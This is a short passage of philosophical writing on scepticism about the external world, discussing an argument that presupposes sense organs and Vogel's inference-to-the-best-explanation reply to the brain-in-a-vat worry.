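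A solipsist couldn't use this argument, because it assumes that sense organs exist. But it is meant for people who refuse to begin with private experience, and they do believe in sense organs. They need to say which step of the argument is wrong, because rejecting Descartes's theory of the mind isn't enough to dismiss the sceptic.

Vogel himself rejects the last one, because he thinks we can know that we aren't brains in vats by considering what best explains our experience. That answer treats experience as evidence, as Descartes did. Someone who refuses to start from experience still has to answer the sceptic, but without what Vogel considers the best evidence for doing so.
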